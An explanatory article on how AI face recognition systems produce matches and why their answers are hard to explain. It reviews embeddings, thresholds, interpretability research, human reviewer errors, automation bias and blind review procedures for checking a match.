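# Checking an AI identification when the system cannot explain its answer

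## How an identification system reaches its answer and why users cannot follow it

AI identification systems compare a sample from an unknown source with information about known sources and report the closest match. The sample can be a face in a security video, a voice on a phone line, a DNA mixture from a door handle or a photograph of a bird. Methods differ by field. DNA software usually reports a likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is if two samples share a source than if they do not), while a species classifier picks from a fixed set of categories instead of searching through stored individuals. Users in each field face much the same problem, called opacity. They cannot follow how the system produced its output, whether because of the model, secrecy or missing records. An investigator typically gets a name, perhaps a score, and little else. Face recognition is the best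 example to examine because researchers, testing laboratories and courts have all spent years on it.

### One face search, from picture to name

A search starts with a probe image, the picture of an unknown person that an operator gives the system. In police work this is often a frame from a surveillance video, and the operator may edit it first. *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (Lerer, 2025), filed by New Jersey's public defender in a dispute over face recognition records, describes some of these edits. Some software rotates the head to face the camera and evens out the light. At the New York Police Department, operators have pasted other people's features over the probe, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and blurred the picture. The brief argues for the defence, but it notes that the prosecution never disputed its account of how these systems work.

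Software then finds the face in the picture, crops it and lines it up in a standard position. The crop can be tiny. The four research networks that Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, took apart all work from a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations whose settings come from training on millions of labelled photographs, turns that square into an embedding: a list of numbers that stands in for the face. Modern systems often use 512 numbers, according to Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*. (Much of the literature calls the list a template.)

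The system has already done the same to every picture in its gallery, the stored images of known people, such as mugshots or driving licence photographs. It then compares the probe's embedding with each stored one and produces a similarity score, a number for how close the two embeddings are. This step is easy to understand, and the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the comparison code as usually quite simple.

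Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and the probe came out as (2, 1, 2). A common way to score two embeddings is cosine similarity. Multiply the numbers pair by pair, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The probe has length 3. A gallery image of a man named Adams has the embedding (6, 2, 3), with length 7. The products add up to 12 + 2 + 6 = 20, and 20 divided by 3 × 7 is 0.95. A score of 1 would mean that the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and 0 that they are at right angles. Here is the whole gallery:

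| Person | Embedding | Similarity to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | (6, 2, 3) | 0.95 |
| Baker | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 |
| Clark | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.44 |
| Davis | (2, −2, −1) | 0.00 |

The last automatic step turns scores into an answer. The system can report a match for any score above a set threshold, return a candidate list of the highest-scoring gallery images in rank order, or combine the two. With a threshold of 0.90, the system returns only Adams. In an investigation, a human operator then reviews the candidates and decides which one, if any, to pass on as a lead.

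Real scores are very different from the ones in the table. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) tested AdaFace, a widely used research network, on a set of celebrity photographs. Two pictures of the same person scored 0.51 on average, and two pictures of different people scored 0.08. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) gives a recognition threshold of 0.25 for a version of AdaFace and 0.2 for another network, SwinFace. A score of 0.51 is therefore an ordinary result for a true match under AdaFace, not a 51 percent chance that the match is correct. Commercial vendors each use their own scale.

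### Verification, search, and the person who is not in the gallery

The searches described so far are identification, a one-to-many comparison to find who in a gallery most resembles the probe. Verification is a one-to-one comparison to check whether two samples come from the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. XAIface's *Progress report on influencing factors and models*, from a European research project on explaining face recognition, phrases the two tasks as the questions "Who are you?" and "Are you who you say you are?" Both tasks use the same arithmetic, but their risks are quite different.

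In verification, the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that score below it. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In the toy gallery, if the man in the probe is Adams, a threshold of 0.85 would wrongly match Baker too, and one of 0.96 would miss Adams. No threshold eliminates both errors on real faces, because the scores overlap. In the celebrity photographs, the standard deviation was 0.17 for same-person scores and 0.12 for different-person scores, which is enough spread for the lowest same-person scores to fall well below the highest different-person scores. According to the National Academies, two pictures of one person can score low because of changes in appearance or loss of detail.

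Searching a larger gallery produces more false matches on average. If the threshold lets through one in a million comparisons between different people, someone trying to unlock a stranger's phone gets one such chance per attempt. A search of 12.4 million strangers makes 12.4 million comparisons, and on average about twelve of them will score above the threshold.

Large searches can still be useful. Kim and colleagues report that the best systems in US government tests failed to find the right person in only 0.13 percent of searches of a 12.4-million-image gallery. But those tests compared visa photographs with pictures taken at the border. On a benchmark of surveillance video with only 202 subjects, the best method in the same survey put the right person first 73 percent of the time. Accuracy in border tests is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on footage from a shop's camera.

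Both of those figures also assume that the gallery contains the right person. If we remove Adams from the toy gallery and repeat the search with the threshold at 0.90, the system correctly returns an empty list. If the operator has instead asked for the top two candidates, the system returns Baker and Clark. Baker now ranks first with a score of 0.89, which looks high but is the same score as before. The software only sorts the scores and keeps the top two, so it will return names from any non-empty gallery, whether or not the right person is in it.

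A search usually has two controls, the number of top matches to return and the threshold score that a gallery image must reach to be listed. NPL (2025), a test report by the UK's National Physical Laboratory on a police algorithm, describes both and adds that no returned candidate should score above the threshold if the gallery holds no image of the person. In criminal investigations, however, the system runs without a threshold, according to the National Academies passages that Lerer quotes, and the algorithm "returns candidates whether the subject is in the database or not." According to the same passages, such a search has a false positive identification rate of 100 percent, and the primary source of false matches is the person's absence from the gallery.

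Police may run a search without a minimum score because the images they search with are often poor, and a poor image lowers even the true match's score. A threshold strict enough to exclude strangers would also exclude many of the people police are looking for. Leaving the threshold off is defensible when a trained person treats the list as a set of leads, but it becomes dangerous when someone later in the process assumes that the first person on the list is the one police want.

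### Why nobody can read nose width off an embedding

Early face identification systems stored distances between landmarks on the face, such as the gap between the eyes or the width of the nose, which an examiner could have checked with a ruler. Networks trained on labelled photographs replaced those measurements during the 2010s. Kim and colleagues call the features these networks produce highly discriminative but opaque, since the network blends scars, expression, age and everything else visible into one list of numbers.

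The reason is that training rewards the network only for placing pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people far apart. It doesn't reward the network for giving any slot a particular meaning, such as keeping the nose in slot 17. In the toy example, rotating the whole three-dimensional space turns every embedding by the same amount. One such rotation takes the probe from (2, 1, 2) to (2.33, 1.33, 1.33) and Adams from (6, 2, 3) to (5.33, 4.33, 1.33). Their similarity is still 0.95, and every other score in the gallery is also unchanged. But the three slots' contributions to the similarity change from 0.57, 0.10 and 0.29 to 0.59, 0.28 and 0.08. Anyone who had concluded from the first set of contributions that the second slot hardly mattered to the match would have to withdraw that conclusion, even though the system gives the same answers as before.

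The arithmetic of a match can be inspected, but it doesn't explain the match. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, using a real network with 512 output units, one for each number in the embedding. They kept only random subsets of the units and measured how well each subset could tell 3,531 people apart. Their measure was the chance that a same-person pair scores higher than a different-person pair, where 0.5 is guessing. All 512 units scored nearly 1.0, sixteen scored 0.95, four scored 0.80, and two scored 0.72, and it did not matter which units they picked.

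The system spread information about each face across 512 units, rather than storing the nose in one place and the chin in another. Every unit helped to separate people, and identity accounted for 69 percent of the variation in an average unit's response. Sex accounted for less than half a percent, and the angle of the head for even less. Yet the full set of units could be used to predict the person's sex correctly 91 percent of the time and the head's angle to within about seven degrees. Parde and colleagues found that particular weighted mixtures of all 512 responses did separate identity, sex and viewpoint, but each individual unit combined all three.

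Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) are less pessimistic about single units. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, they identified a subset of units that respond selectively to particular identities and found that these units matter for recognition. This can be reconciled with the results of Parde and colleagues, who expected many of their own units to look "tuned" to certain people because identity affects every unit so strongly. Units that respond to certain people still do not represent a single facial feature, such as nose width.

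If the meaning is in the directions, researchers may be able to find and name them, and much of the work since 2025 tries to do so. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of 1,965 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" and "male", to check whether people who share a label sit at different distances from each other than people who do not. The distances differed for a large majority of labels in five networks trained only on identity. Men and women fell into visibly separate regions. In casework, two strangers can therefore score as similar partly because they share a sex or some other broad trait, and the score will not show this.

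Rot and colleagues analysed the embedding further with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero for any given face, in the hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable thing. They found entries for infants, eyeglasses, baseball caps and older men with beards. When they asked 89 people to say what the pictures behind an entry had in common, 98 percent agreed on infants, but only 17 percent came up with "large forehead", which is about the closest the study gets to a measurement an examiner might want. Among the entries that are non-zero for more than a tenth of all faces, Rot and colleagues saw no discernible pattern in the overwhelming majority of those they examined. Many of the rarest entries were non-zero for too few pictures to interpret, or for only one person.

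They also edited photographs to remove a beard, a cap or a pair of glasses, and the corresponding entry dropped to zero or close to it. The network still recognised the person. For the beards, the embeddings before and after the edit had an average similarity of 0.73, far above the threshold of 0.25. Most of these tests used only sixteen photographs, but later work had a similar result. Todorov and colleagues automated the search for nameable directions in four networks, then pushed embeddings hard along each direction in turn. The most damaging push raised the false non-match rate by half a percentage point. They set the threshold at a lenient one false match in a hundred and did not measure whether the pushes also create false matches. Still, the result suggests that a match does not depend on any single nameable feature. A true account of why two faces matched would have to cover hundreds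 of small similarities, most of which have no name.

An embedding can still reveal information about the image it came from. In September 2026, Rubab and colleagues showed that a single linear map, which takes a few seconds to compute, can convert embeddings from a face network into the embedding space of a general model trained on pictures and captions. A user can then search the converted embeddings with phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses", almost as accurately as with the general model's own embeddings. An image generator can also turn them into faces that match the originals on 76 to 83 percent of seven broad attributes, compared with about 60 percent for unrelated faces. Rubab and colleagues could also name some well-known people without a gallery. The generated faces did not preserve the fine details that identify a person, which the researchers attribute to the generator.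 Decoders built specifically for faces already produce much closer likenesses.

An examiner could use a second model to reconstruct the face from the embedding and measure the nose, but they would be measuring an image that the model generated to fit the embedding's numbers. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what information the embedding holds, not how much the nose contributed to the score of 0.95 for Adams.

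### What science could open up, and what only disclosure can

The opacity described so far comes from the model's complexity. It is the only source of opacity that better science could plausibly reduce, and research over the past two years has made real progress. Publishing the model does not remove this opacity. Rubab and colleagues used face networks that anyone can download, but nobody can yet explain in plain words why one of them matched a given pair.

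The vendor's secrecy is a separate obstacle. A company may withhold its training photographs, the design of its network and the meaning of its score scale, and better interpretability methods would not oblige it to disclose them. Secrecy also obstructs research. The autoencoder of Todorov and colleagues took about twenty minutes to train on one graphics card, and the companion model that turns embeddings back into pictures took about a day, so computing power is hardly the problem. But the training used embeddings of some 17 million face images, and a customer who sees only a ranked list of mugshots has no embeddings to work with. Kim and colleagues add that commercial templates often contain more than the embedding, such as quality indicators or several embeddings at once. Findings about research networks may therefore apply to a police product only in general terms.

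Users also lack some information about the particular search because nobody passed it on or wrote it down. This includes which picture the operator used, what edits they made, which gallery they searched, which software version they used, whether a threshold was on, and who else was on the list. All of this is easy to understand, and a clerk could record it.

The New Jersey case behind Lerer's brief shows how much information about a search can be missing. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021, an informant watched a video and recognised a man by his nickname. An officer took a photograph from that man's Instagram account, ran it through a face recognition tool and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. When the defence asked for the records, the prosecution produced what appear to be the results of two searches with different engines. One engine had ranked Miles eighth, and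 the other had returned five pictures of him and five of other people. The state police wrote that they had no record of any request in the case, which left it unclear where the results had come from. This account comes from the defence. None of the gaps in it comes from the use of neural networks, so a completely interpretable model would not have filled them. Only disclosure, which some courts have begun to order, can do that, and only if someone kept the records.

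XAIface groups the factors that affect a face recognition result into image quality, changes in the person (such as age or make-up), and the model's design and training. Researchers can measure how much each factor matters in general, but applying those measurements to a single search requires disclosure of the facts of that search.

### What would count as an explanation

Arguments about AI identification often confuse transparency, explicability, explanation and justification. Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, write that explainable AI aims to make a system's decisions transparent and understandable by humans, which conflates transparency with understandability. Transparency is openness about a system and its use, including the vendor, version, settings, gallery and test results. A system is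 explicable if someone with the right access and training could trace how it gets from input to output. An explanation is the account a person actually receives of a particular answer. A justification is a good reason to believe that the answer is right.

In practice, an explanation of a match and a justification for relying on it do not always go together. An examiner who knows that a system makes very few errors on pictures like the one at hand has some justification for relying on its match, even without an explanation of it. When Adams is missing from the gallery, the toy system's choice of Baker can be explained completely, down to the last multiplication, even though Baker is the wrong man.

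*Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, by Phillips and Przybocki (2020) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out how biometric systems should explain their decisions to users. The first principle, Explanation, requires a system to supply some evidence or reason with every decision. This requirement is deliberately minimal, since the evidence need not be correct or even make sense, and Phillips and Przybocki would accept a bare confidence score from a voice system. The next principle, Interpretable, requires that the intended users understand the explanation and can use it to do their job, so one system may need different explanations for different audiences.

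Explanation Accuracy requires an explanation to describe how the system actually reached its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. (The paper's one-line summary of this principle is almost the same as its summary of Interpretable, but the longer discussion makes the meaning clear.) Phillips and Przybocki treat it as independent of decision accuracy, which laboratories have measured for decades. In their example, a system correctly labels an object as a car and explains that it has four wheels and is the right size, but it actually matched the object to a similar car in its training pictures. The answer is right, but the plausible explanation is false. A face system that pointed to the nose, in words or with a saliency map (a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output), could mislead an examiner in the same way. Phillips and Przybocki wrote that researchers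 had no performance metrics for explanations at the time.

The last principle, Knowledge Limits, is that a system should answer only under the conditions its makers designed and tested it for, and should flag any other case. A system built to compare frontal faces should reject two profiles and alert the operator. A search that returns ten candidates for any picture, without warning that a face is blurred or half-hidden, does not meet this standard.

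How much explanation is enough depends on who is asking and how much time they have. Phillips and Przybocki describe a patrol officer in the middle of an incident, who needs only minimal support for a match, and a detective building a case, who needs enough to support an arrest. A jury needs to hear in lay terms how the system performs in similar and dissimilar situations. A convicted person preparing an appeal may want to examine every detail of the finding. A ranked list of faces with scores gives all of these people the same information. It comes closest to meeting the needs of the officer, who also has the least time to question it.

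## Comparing the images without the system's help

Anyone who has both the probe image and the candidate's photograph can compare the two faces directly, without records from the vendor or an understanding of the network. Many agencies already rely on a human reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. The comparison is hard because a wrong match usually looks like the person in the probe image.

### How examiners compare two faces

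The skill that lets people recognise their friends at a glance, even in bad photographs, mostly doesn't work on strangers. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) puts the average person's error rate at 20 to 30 percent on standard tests with unfamiliar faces, even under good laboratory conditions. Professional experience does not reliably help. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did about as well as untrained people.

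Forensic facial examiners learn to set aside their overall impression and compare the two faces feature by feature. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) trace this method to the guidelines of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group. The group also defines the role of "facial reviewer", a person who checks the candidate list from a search.

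In a feature-by-feature comparison, the examiner works through the hairline, brows, eyes, nose, mouth, ears and jaw, and then any scars, moles or tattoos. For each one they note whether the two pictures match, differ or don't show enough to tell. They then consider whether the camera position or image quality could explain any difference. A nose can look wider because the camera was close, and a mole can disappear in a blurred frame, but it is hard to explain differently shaped ears this way if both pictures are sharp and were taken a month apart. The examiner also considers how common each matching feature is, since thousands of men in a large gallery will have a square jaw but very few will have a particular scar. The examiner may also have details that weren't available to the system, since a small mole may be lost in the tiny square image that a network works from.

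Trained examiners are much better than the public at comparing faces. On a 2018 proficiency test from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, examiners, untrained people and super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces) judged the same 20 difficult pairs. Their scores use the same accuracy measure that Parde and colleagues used for their network, where guessing earns 50 percent. Untrained people scored 76 percent, super-recognisers 88 percent and examiners 91 percent. Laboratories where two to seven staff gave a joint answer scored 97 percent.

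Examiners spent an average of nearly nine hours on the 20 pairs, while super-recognisers spent about one hour. The time seems to matter. In another test, examiners did no better than students with two seconds per pair and outperformed them only with 30.

The two expert groups also made different mistakes. Almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors on the proficiency test were confident "same person" answers about two different people. The examiners made no errors of that kind, and they called about one pair in eleven inconclusive. This difference matters far more to an innocent suspect than the three points between 88 and 91. It may depend on the task, though, since *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites work in which super-recognisers were more reluctant than other people to declare a match on hard pairs.

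Few of the people who review face searches belong to either group. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a 2023 US government audit that found only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Anyone who receives a "human-verified" match should therefore ask who verified it, what training they had and how long they looked.

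### What 801 untrained reviewers made of the systems' mistakes

Edakoth and colleagues collected pairs of faces that are difficult for commercial face recognition algorithms, because reviewers have to catch those algorithms' mistakes. Most face-matching tests use pairs that people found difficult. The researchers began with passport-style photographs of just under 2,100 people and four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million comparisons between different people. These four thresholds are the boundaries of three bands of false matches, from similar faces to very similar ones.

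Edakoth and colleagues took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band for each algorithm, after removing twins and making sure that nobody appeared twice in one set. In one case they had to move down to the next pair. They added three pairs that showed the same person, choosing the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit and were not told the algorithm's results. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

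The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the lowest band and 21 percent in the highest. They recognised only 67 percent of the true matches, although every true match had scored higher than every false one.

Human review is still worthwhile at strict thresholds, as the absolute numbers show. Of a million pairs of different people, by definition 1,000 score above the one-in-1,000 threshold and 100 above the one-in-10,000 threshold, which leaves 900 in the lowest band. The other bands hold 90 and 9.

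| Band of false match rates | Pairs per million | Share reviewers accept | Wrong acceptances per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10% | about 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 9 | 21% | 2 |

The middle share comes from two numbers that Edakoth and colleagues use to describe the reviewers in each band. Sensitivity (d′) is how well people tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion (c) is how much resemblance they require before they say "same". The share of false matches they accept is the area of a standard bell curve below −c − d′/2. In the middle band, d′ is 1.70 and c is 0.41, so reviewers accept about 10 percent of false matches, the area below −1.26.

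A real threshold lets through everything above it, so the rows have to be added up. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the system passes 1,000 false matches per million comparisons, and reviewers accept about 88 of them. At one in 100,000, it passes ten, and they accept two or three. The stricter setting is safer overall, but reviewers are more than twice as likely to accept each false match it passes.

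These figures are probably too high for photographs of this quality, because the study used the hardest pairs in each band. Other features of the study make them too low for police work. The photographs were sharp, frontal and evenly lit, whereas surveillance footage usually isn't. The volunteers also did not know that an algorithm had declared a match. And the study stopped at one in a million, because its collection of faces was too small to supply enough closer lookalikes. In a gallery of a million strangers, the top-scoring one will on average be about a one-in-a-million lookalike. When police search a large gallery for someone who isn't in it, the top result will often be harder to reject than anything the volunteers saw. Edakoth and colleagues also expect people to do worse beyond one in a million.

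A reviewer's answer of "same person" is therefore fairly weak evidence that the images don't show two very similar strangers. The volunteers gave that answer for 67 percent of true matches and 21 percent of the highest-band false ones, so they were only about three times as likely to give it when it was correct. An answer of "different people" is not decisive either, since the volunteers answered "different people" or "not sure" for a third of the true matches. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different people" than they would be at work.

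The choice of algorithm also mattered. In the highest band, the published values of d′ and c imply that reviewers accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from each of two algorithms, 24 percent from a third and 29 percent from the fourth. Yet the four have similar reported error rates, and reviewers recognised true matches about equally often for all of them. With only three pairs per algorithm in each band, one atypical pair could account for much of the gap. Still, an agency that chooses software by accuracy alone could end up with a product whose mistakes its staff are unusually bad at spotting.

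### What happens when reviewers see the system's answer

Reviewers normally know that the system has proposed a match, and they often see a score as well. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Howard and colleagues measured it by showing volunteers twelve pairs of faces, with or without a label giving someone else's verdict. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels saw "same person" and the other half saw "different people", so the labels did not indicate the right answer. Volunteers accepted 19 percent of the false matches without a label, 25 percent with the label "same person" and 17 percent with the label "different people".

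People needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label identified the faces as the same person, but the labels did not make them worse at telling faces apart. Their answers shifted by about one step on the scale, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person". The shift was equally large whether they were told the label came from a computer or from another person, even though more of the volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by people than by computers.

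Stewart and Kukucka ran an experiment closer to a police search. They gave 149 members of the public surveillance pictures from real investigations, each with three lookalikes supposedly found by the software. As far as the researchers knew, none of the lookalikes was the man in the picture. In one task, each lookalike had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the lookalike with the 98 as more similar to the man in the picture (4.2 on a seven-point scale) than the one with the 84 (3.2). But the scores had no effect on whom they identified, and each lookalike got about a third of the identifications.

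In the other task, the candidates came with randomly assigned background information instead. One had convictions for similar crimes, another had supposedly been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the military. The candidate with the convictions received 51 percent of the identifications, about twice as many as either of the others. The effect on similarity ratings was smaller and only marginally significant.

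A criminal record might thus do more harm than a score, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the faces in the score task were all white and those in the background task were all Black. Most of the participants were white, and people find faces of other races harder to match. The participants were also inattentive. Only 21 of them made fewer than two mistakes on six simple statements about what they had just seen, and some may have noticed that a man had been in prison without noticing that this gave him an alibi. The most worrying result, which does not depend on comparing the tasks, is that 74 percent of people in the score task and 57 percent in the background task picked someone even though "none of them" was available and correct.

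Irrelevant information also influences trained examiners in other fields. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently when they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. A DNA mixture and a blurred face both leave room for judgement, which outside information can influence.

If reviewers do see the system's output, its form matters. Mueller and colleagues had people rate 160 pairs of faces, first alone and then with a research system's output. One group saw the system's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Only a tenth of the pairs were mismatches, which is closer to an identity check than the usual half. Both groups improved by the same amount, but the group without scores became more inclined to say "match". People who saw scores appropriately changed their ratings less when a score was close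 to the threshold. The system got every pair right, so the experiment could not test whether scores help people catch its mistakes.

Telling reviewers to distrust the system is not a simple remedy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, describe an earlier experiment in which people who trusted automation more also gained more from a mostly accurate system. But on the few pairs that the system got wrong, these people averaged 1.55 correct answers out of two on their own and 1.06 after seeing the system's answer.

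### Why a longer candidate list is riskier

A search can return dozens or hundreds of faces, and each additional stranger is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer has an 8.5 percent chance of accepting any given wrong candidate, as in the lowest band above, and judges each one independently. The chance of accepting at least one is 23 percent for three candidates, 51 percent for eight and 99 percent for fifty. Real reviewers do better, because candidates further down the list tend to look less like the probe and because a reviewer who rejects one lookalike may be more careful with the next. But the risk still rises with the length of the list. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2018 experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which longer lists made people less accurate.

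Even short lists are difficult to check. Howard and colleagues describe a test by White and others in which people compared a probe with eight faces that an algorithm had selected. They were right less than 70 percent of the time, and many of the people they wrongly chose were of the same sex, age group and race as the probe. On a test modelled on the lists that passport officers review, students got 46 percent right, examiners 69 percent and super-recognisers 76 percent.

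Shortening the list can also remove the right person, since a poor probe can push them well down the ranking. In the New Jersey case described earlier, one engine ranked Tybear Miles eighth. A cut after five would have removed him, whether or not he was the right person. A longer list is less likely to miss the right person but gives the reviewer more wrong faces to choose from, so anyone checking a match needs to know how many faces the reviewer saw.

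The order of the list can also mislead. In a fingerprint experiment that Stewart and Kukucka report, researchers secretly shuffled the results of database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

### Combining a human judgement with the machine's

If people and machines make different mistakes, combining their judgements should cancel out some of those mistakes. The simplest way is to have each rate the pair separately, then average the two ratings. Suppose a reviewer rates pairs from 1 (sure they are different) to 5 (sure they are the same), and a system's scores on a set of test pairs run from 0.1 to 0.9. A score of 0.7 is three quarters of the way up the system's range, which is 4 on the reviewer's scale. If the reviewer gave the pair a 2, the combined rating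 is 3, which puts the pair back in the undecided middle of the scale.

*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 84 pairs of faces with 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. On the same accuracy measure as the proficiency test, the machine alone scored 0.947 out of 1. Averaging its ratings with a person's usually improved on that, even when the person was less accurate than the machine, as long as they scored at least 0.855 alone, which is 0.092 below the machine.

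Beyond that gap, including the person's answer usually reduced accuracy. When the researchers averaged the machine's answers with each person's, a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the machine alone, and the worst fell to 0.874. When they averaged only for people within the gap and otherwise used the machine's answer, the mean rose slightly, from 0.962 to 0.969, and no combination was less accurate than the machine alone. Well-chosen pairs of people without a machine did about as well on this test, but not on a second one.

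An agency can't simply adopt the figure of 0.092. On the second test, which used 20 pairs and another network, the acceptable gap was twice as large, at 0.188. Phillips and colleagues also worked out each limit from the same answers they used to measure the benefit. To use the method, an agency would have to test its own reviewers and system on the same realistic pairs. Half of the pairs in the main test showed the same person, so the machine's ratings covered a wide range. In a search, however, every face on the candidate list is there because the machine scored it highly, so averaging in that score is likely to push every candidate's rating towards "same" without doing much to separate one candidate from another.

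The benefit also depends on people and machines making different mistakes, but their mistakes partly overlap. In one of the experiments by Kokje and colleagues, people judging alone made errors on about 11 percent of the pairs that the system got right and 26 percent of those that it got wrong. Skilled reviewers may also share the system's mistakes. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) reports on a University of Notre Dame study of 4,000 people, which found that those with a better natural ability for faces agreed more closely with face recognition algorithms. Part of that agreement must come from both being right more often. But when a gifted reviewer and a system agree on a lookalike, they may be responding to the same resemblance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

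### Compare first, record the judgement, then see the score

The experiments on labels and background information suggest an obvious precaution, which is to have the reviewer judge the faces before learning anything else. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a version of it, drawn from a general method for reducing bias in forensic work. Put together with the other findings, it comes to this:

1. A colleague prepares the material. The reviewer receives the original, unedited probe and the candidates in random order, without names, scores, ranks, heat maps or criminal records. The colleague keeps the original list on file.
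2. The reviewer studies the probe alone and writes down which features it shows clearly enough to compare.
3. The reviewer compares one candidate at a time, feature by feature, knowing that the right person may not be there.
4. For each candidate, the reviewer records a judgement on a graded scale that includes "cannot tell", with reasons.
5. The reviewer then sees the score and the threshold. Any change of mind goes next to the first judgement and does not replace it.
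6. A second reviewer repeats the comparison without knowing what the first one decided. (The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a match in some uses.)

There is good evidence for hiding the system's answer at the start. Howard and colleagues found that a simple label clearly shifted people's judgments, and the fingerprint experiment supports shuffling the list. There is much weaker evidence that people reach better answers if they judge the images before seeing the system's answer.

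In the last experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people matched faces with help from a system that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, they saw the system's answer together with the faces. In another, they decided first and saw its answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

The system was wrong in about 75 of every 1,000 decisions. People who saw its answer immediately went along with 21 of those errors. People who decided first had already made the same mistake in 19 cases, so the system's answer did not alert them. In the other 56, they learned that the system disagreed with them, and in 9 of those they switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. They therefore let through 28 errors, 7 more than the people who saw the answer immediately and 9 more than if they had kept their first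 judgements.

Hua and colleagues also found that people abandon good first judgements. Their 129 participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, decided, and then saw the verdict of a system they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time. Seeing the verdict raised their overall accuracy from 65 to 79 percent. But on the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 31 to 45 percent of its earlier level, depending on the viewing time. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer a third of the time, while those who had said "definitely" did so only one time in fifteen. The participants could not look at the faces again before changing their minds, as a real reviewer could, and each saw only six system errors.

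The main reason to compare the images before seeing the system's answer is that it leaves a record of the reviewer's own judgment. If a reviewer wrote "probably different" at 10:00 and "same person" at 10:05, after seeing a score of 98, a defence lawyer can ask what changed. When the file holds only the final answer, it looks as if a human independently confirmed the match. Recording the reviewer's confidence also helps, because unsure reviewers are the most likely to change their answer to match the system's.

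Reviewers who judge the images before seeing the system's answer can still be influenced by its answers in earlier cases. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who kept seeing "match" verdicts became more inclined to say "match" in their unaided ratings of later pairs, and most of this shift happened early. Learning every day that the system was confident will affect reviewers in a similar way. Stewart and Kukucka suggest mixing in faces of people who cannot be the culprit, such as someone who had died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one of these faces, the agency knows the choice is wrong, and over time it learns how often its reviewers make this mistake. Stewart and Kukucka did not test this, and no experiment described here tested the whole procedure with trained examiners on real casework.

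Lawyers and judges usually meet an identification long after the first reviewer has seen the score and the suspect's name. They can still ask for a fresh comparison by an examiner who knows neither. That examiner should receive the original probe image and a set of photographs that mixes the suspect's with several similar-looking faces, as in an eyewitness lineup. People should choose the other faces, because Mueller and colleagues warn that the faces a system considers similar may not look similar to a human, which would make the suspect stand out. If the probe is too blurred to show any distinctive feature, the examiner should report that the comparison is inconclusive, however high the system's score.

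## Working out what a match score is worth

When two pictures are too poor to compare by eye, people tend to rely on the system's score. The score only measures how similar two embeddings are, but a "93 percent match" in a police report can be misread as a 93 percent chance that the software found the right man. That chance also depends on how many faces the system searched, what the pictures were like and how much other evidence points to the same man.

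### Every vendor has its own scale

AdaFace, the research network described earlier, gives pictures of two strangers an average score of 0.08 and two pictures of the same person an average of 0.51. A vendor that preferred percentages could add 1 to every score, halve the result and multiply by 100. The average score for strangers would then become a "54 percent match", and the average for the same person a "76 percent match". The system would still rank every candidate in the same order and make the same mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that the confidence levels some systems return may not correspond to the true probability that a match is right.

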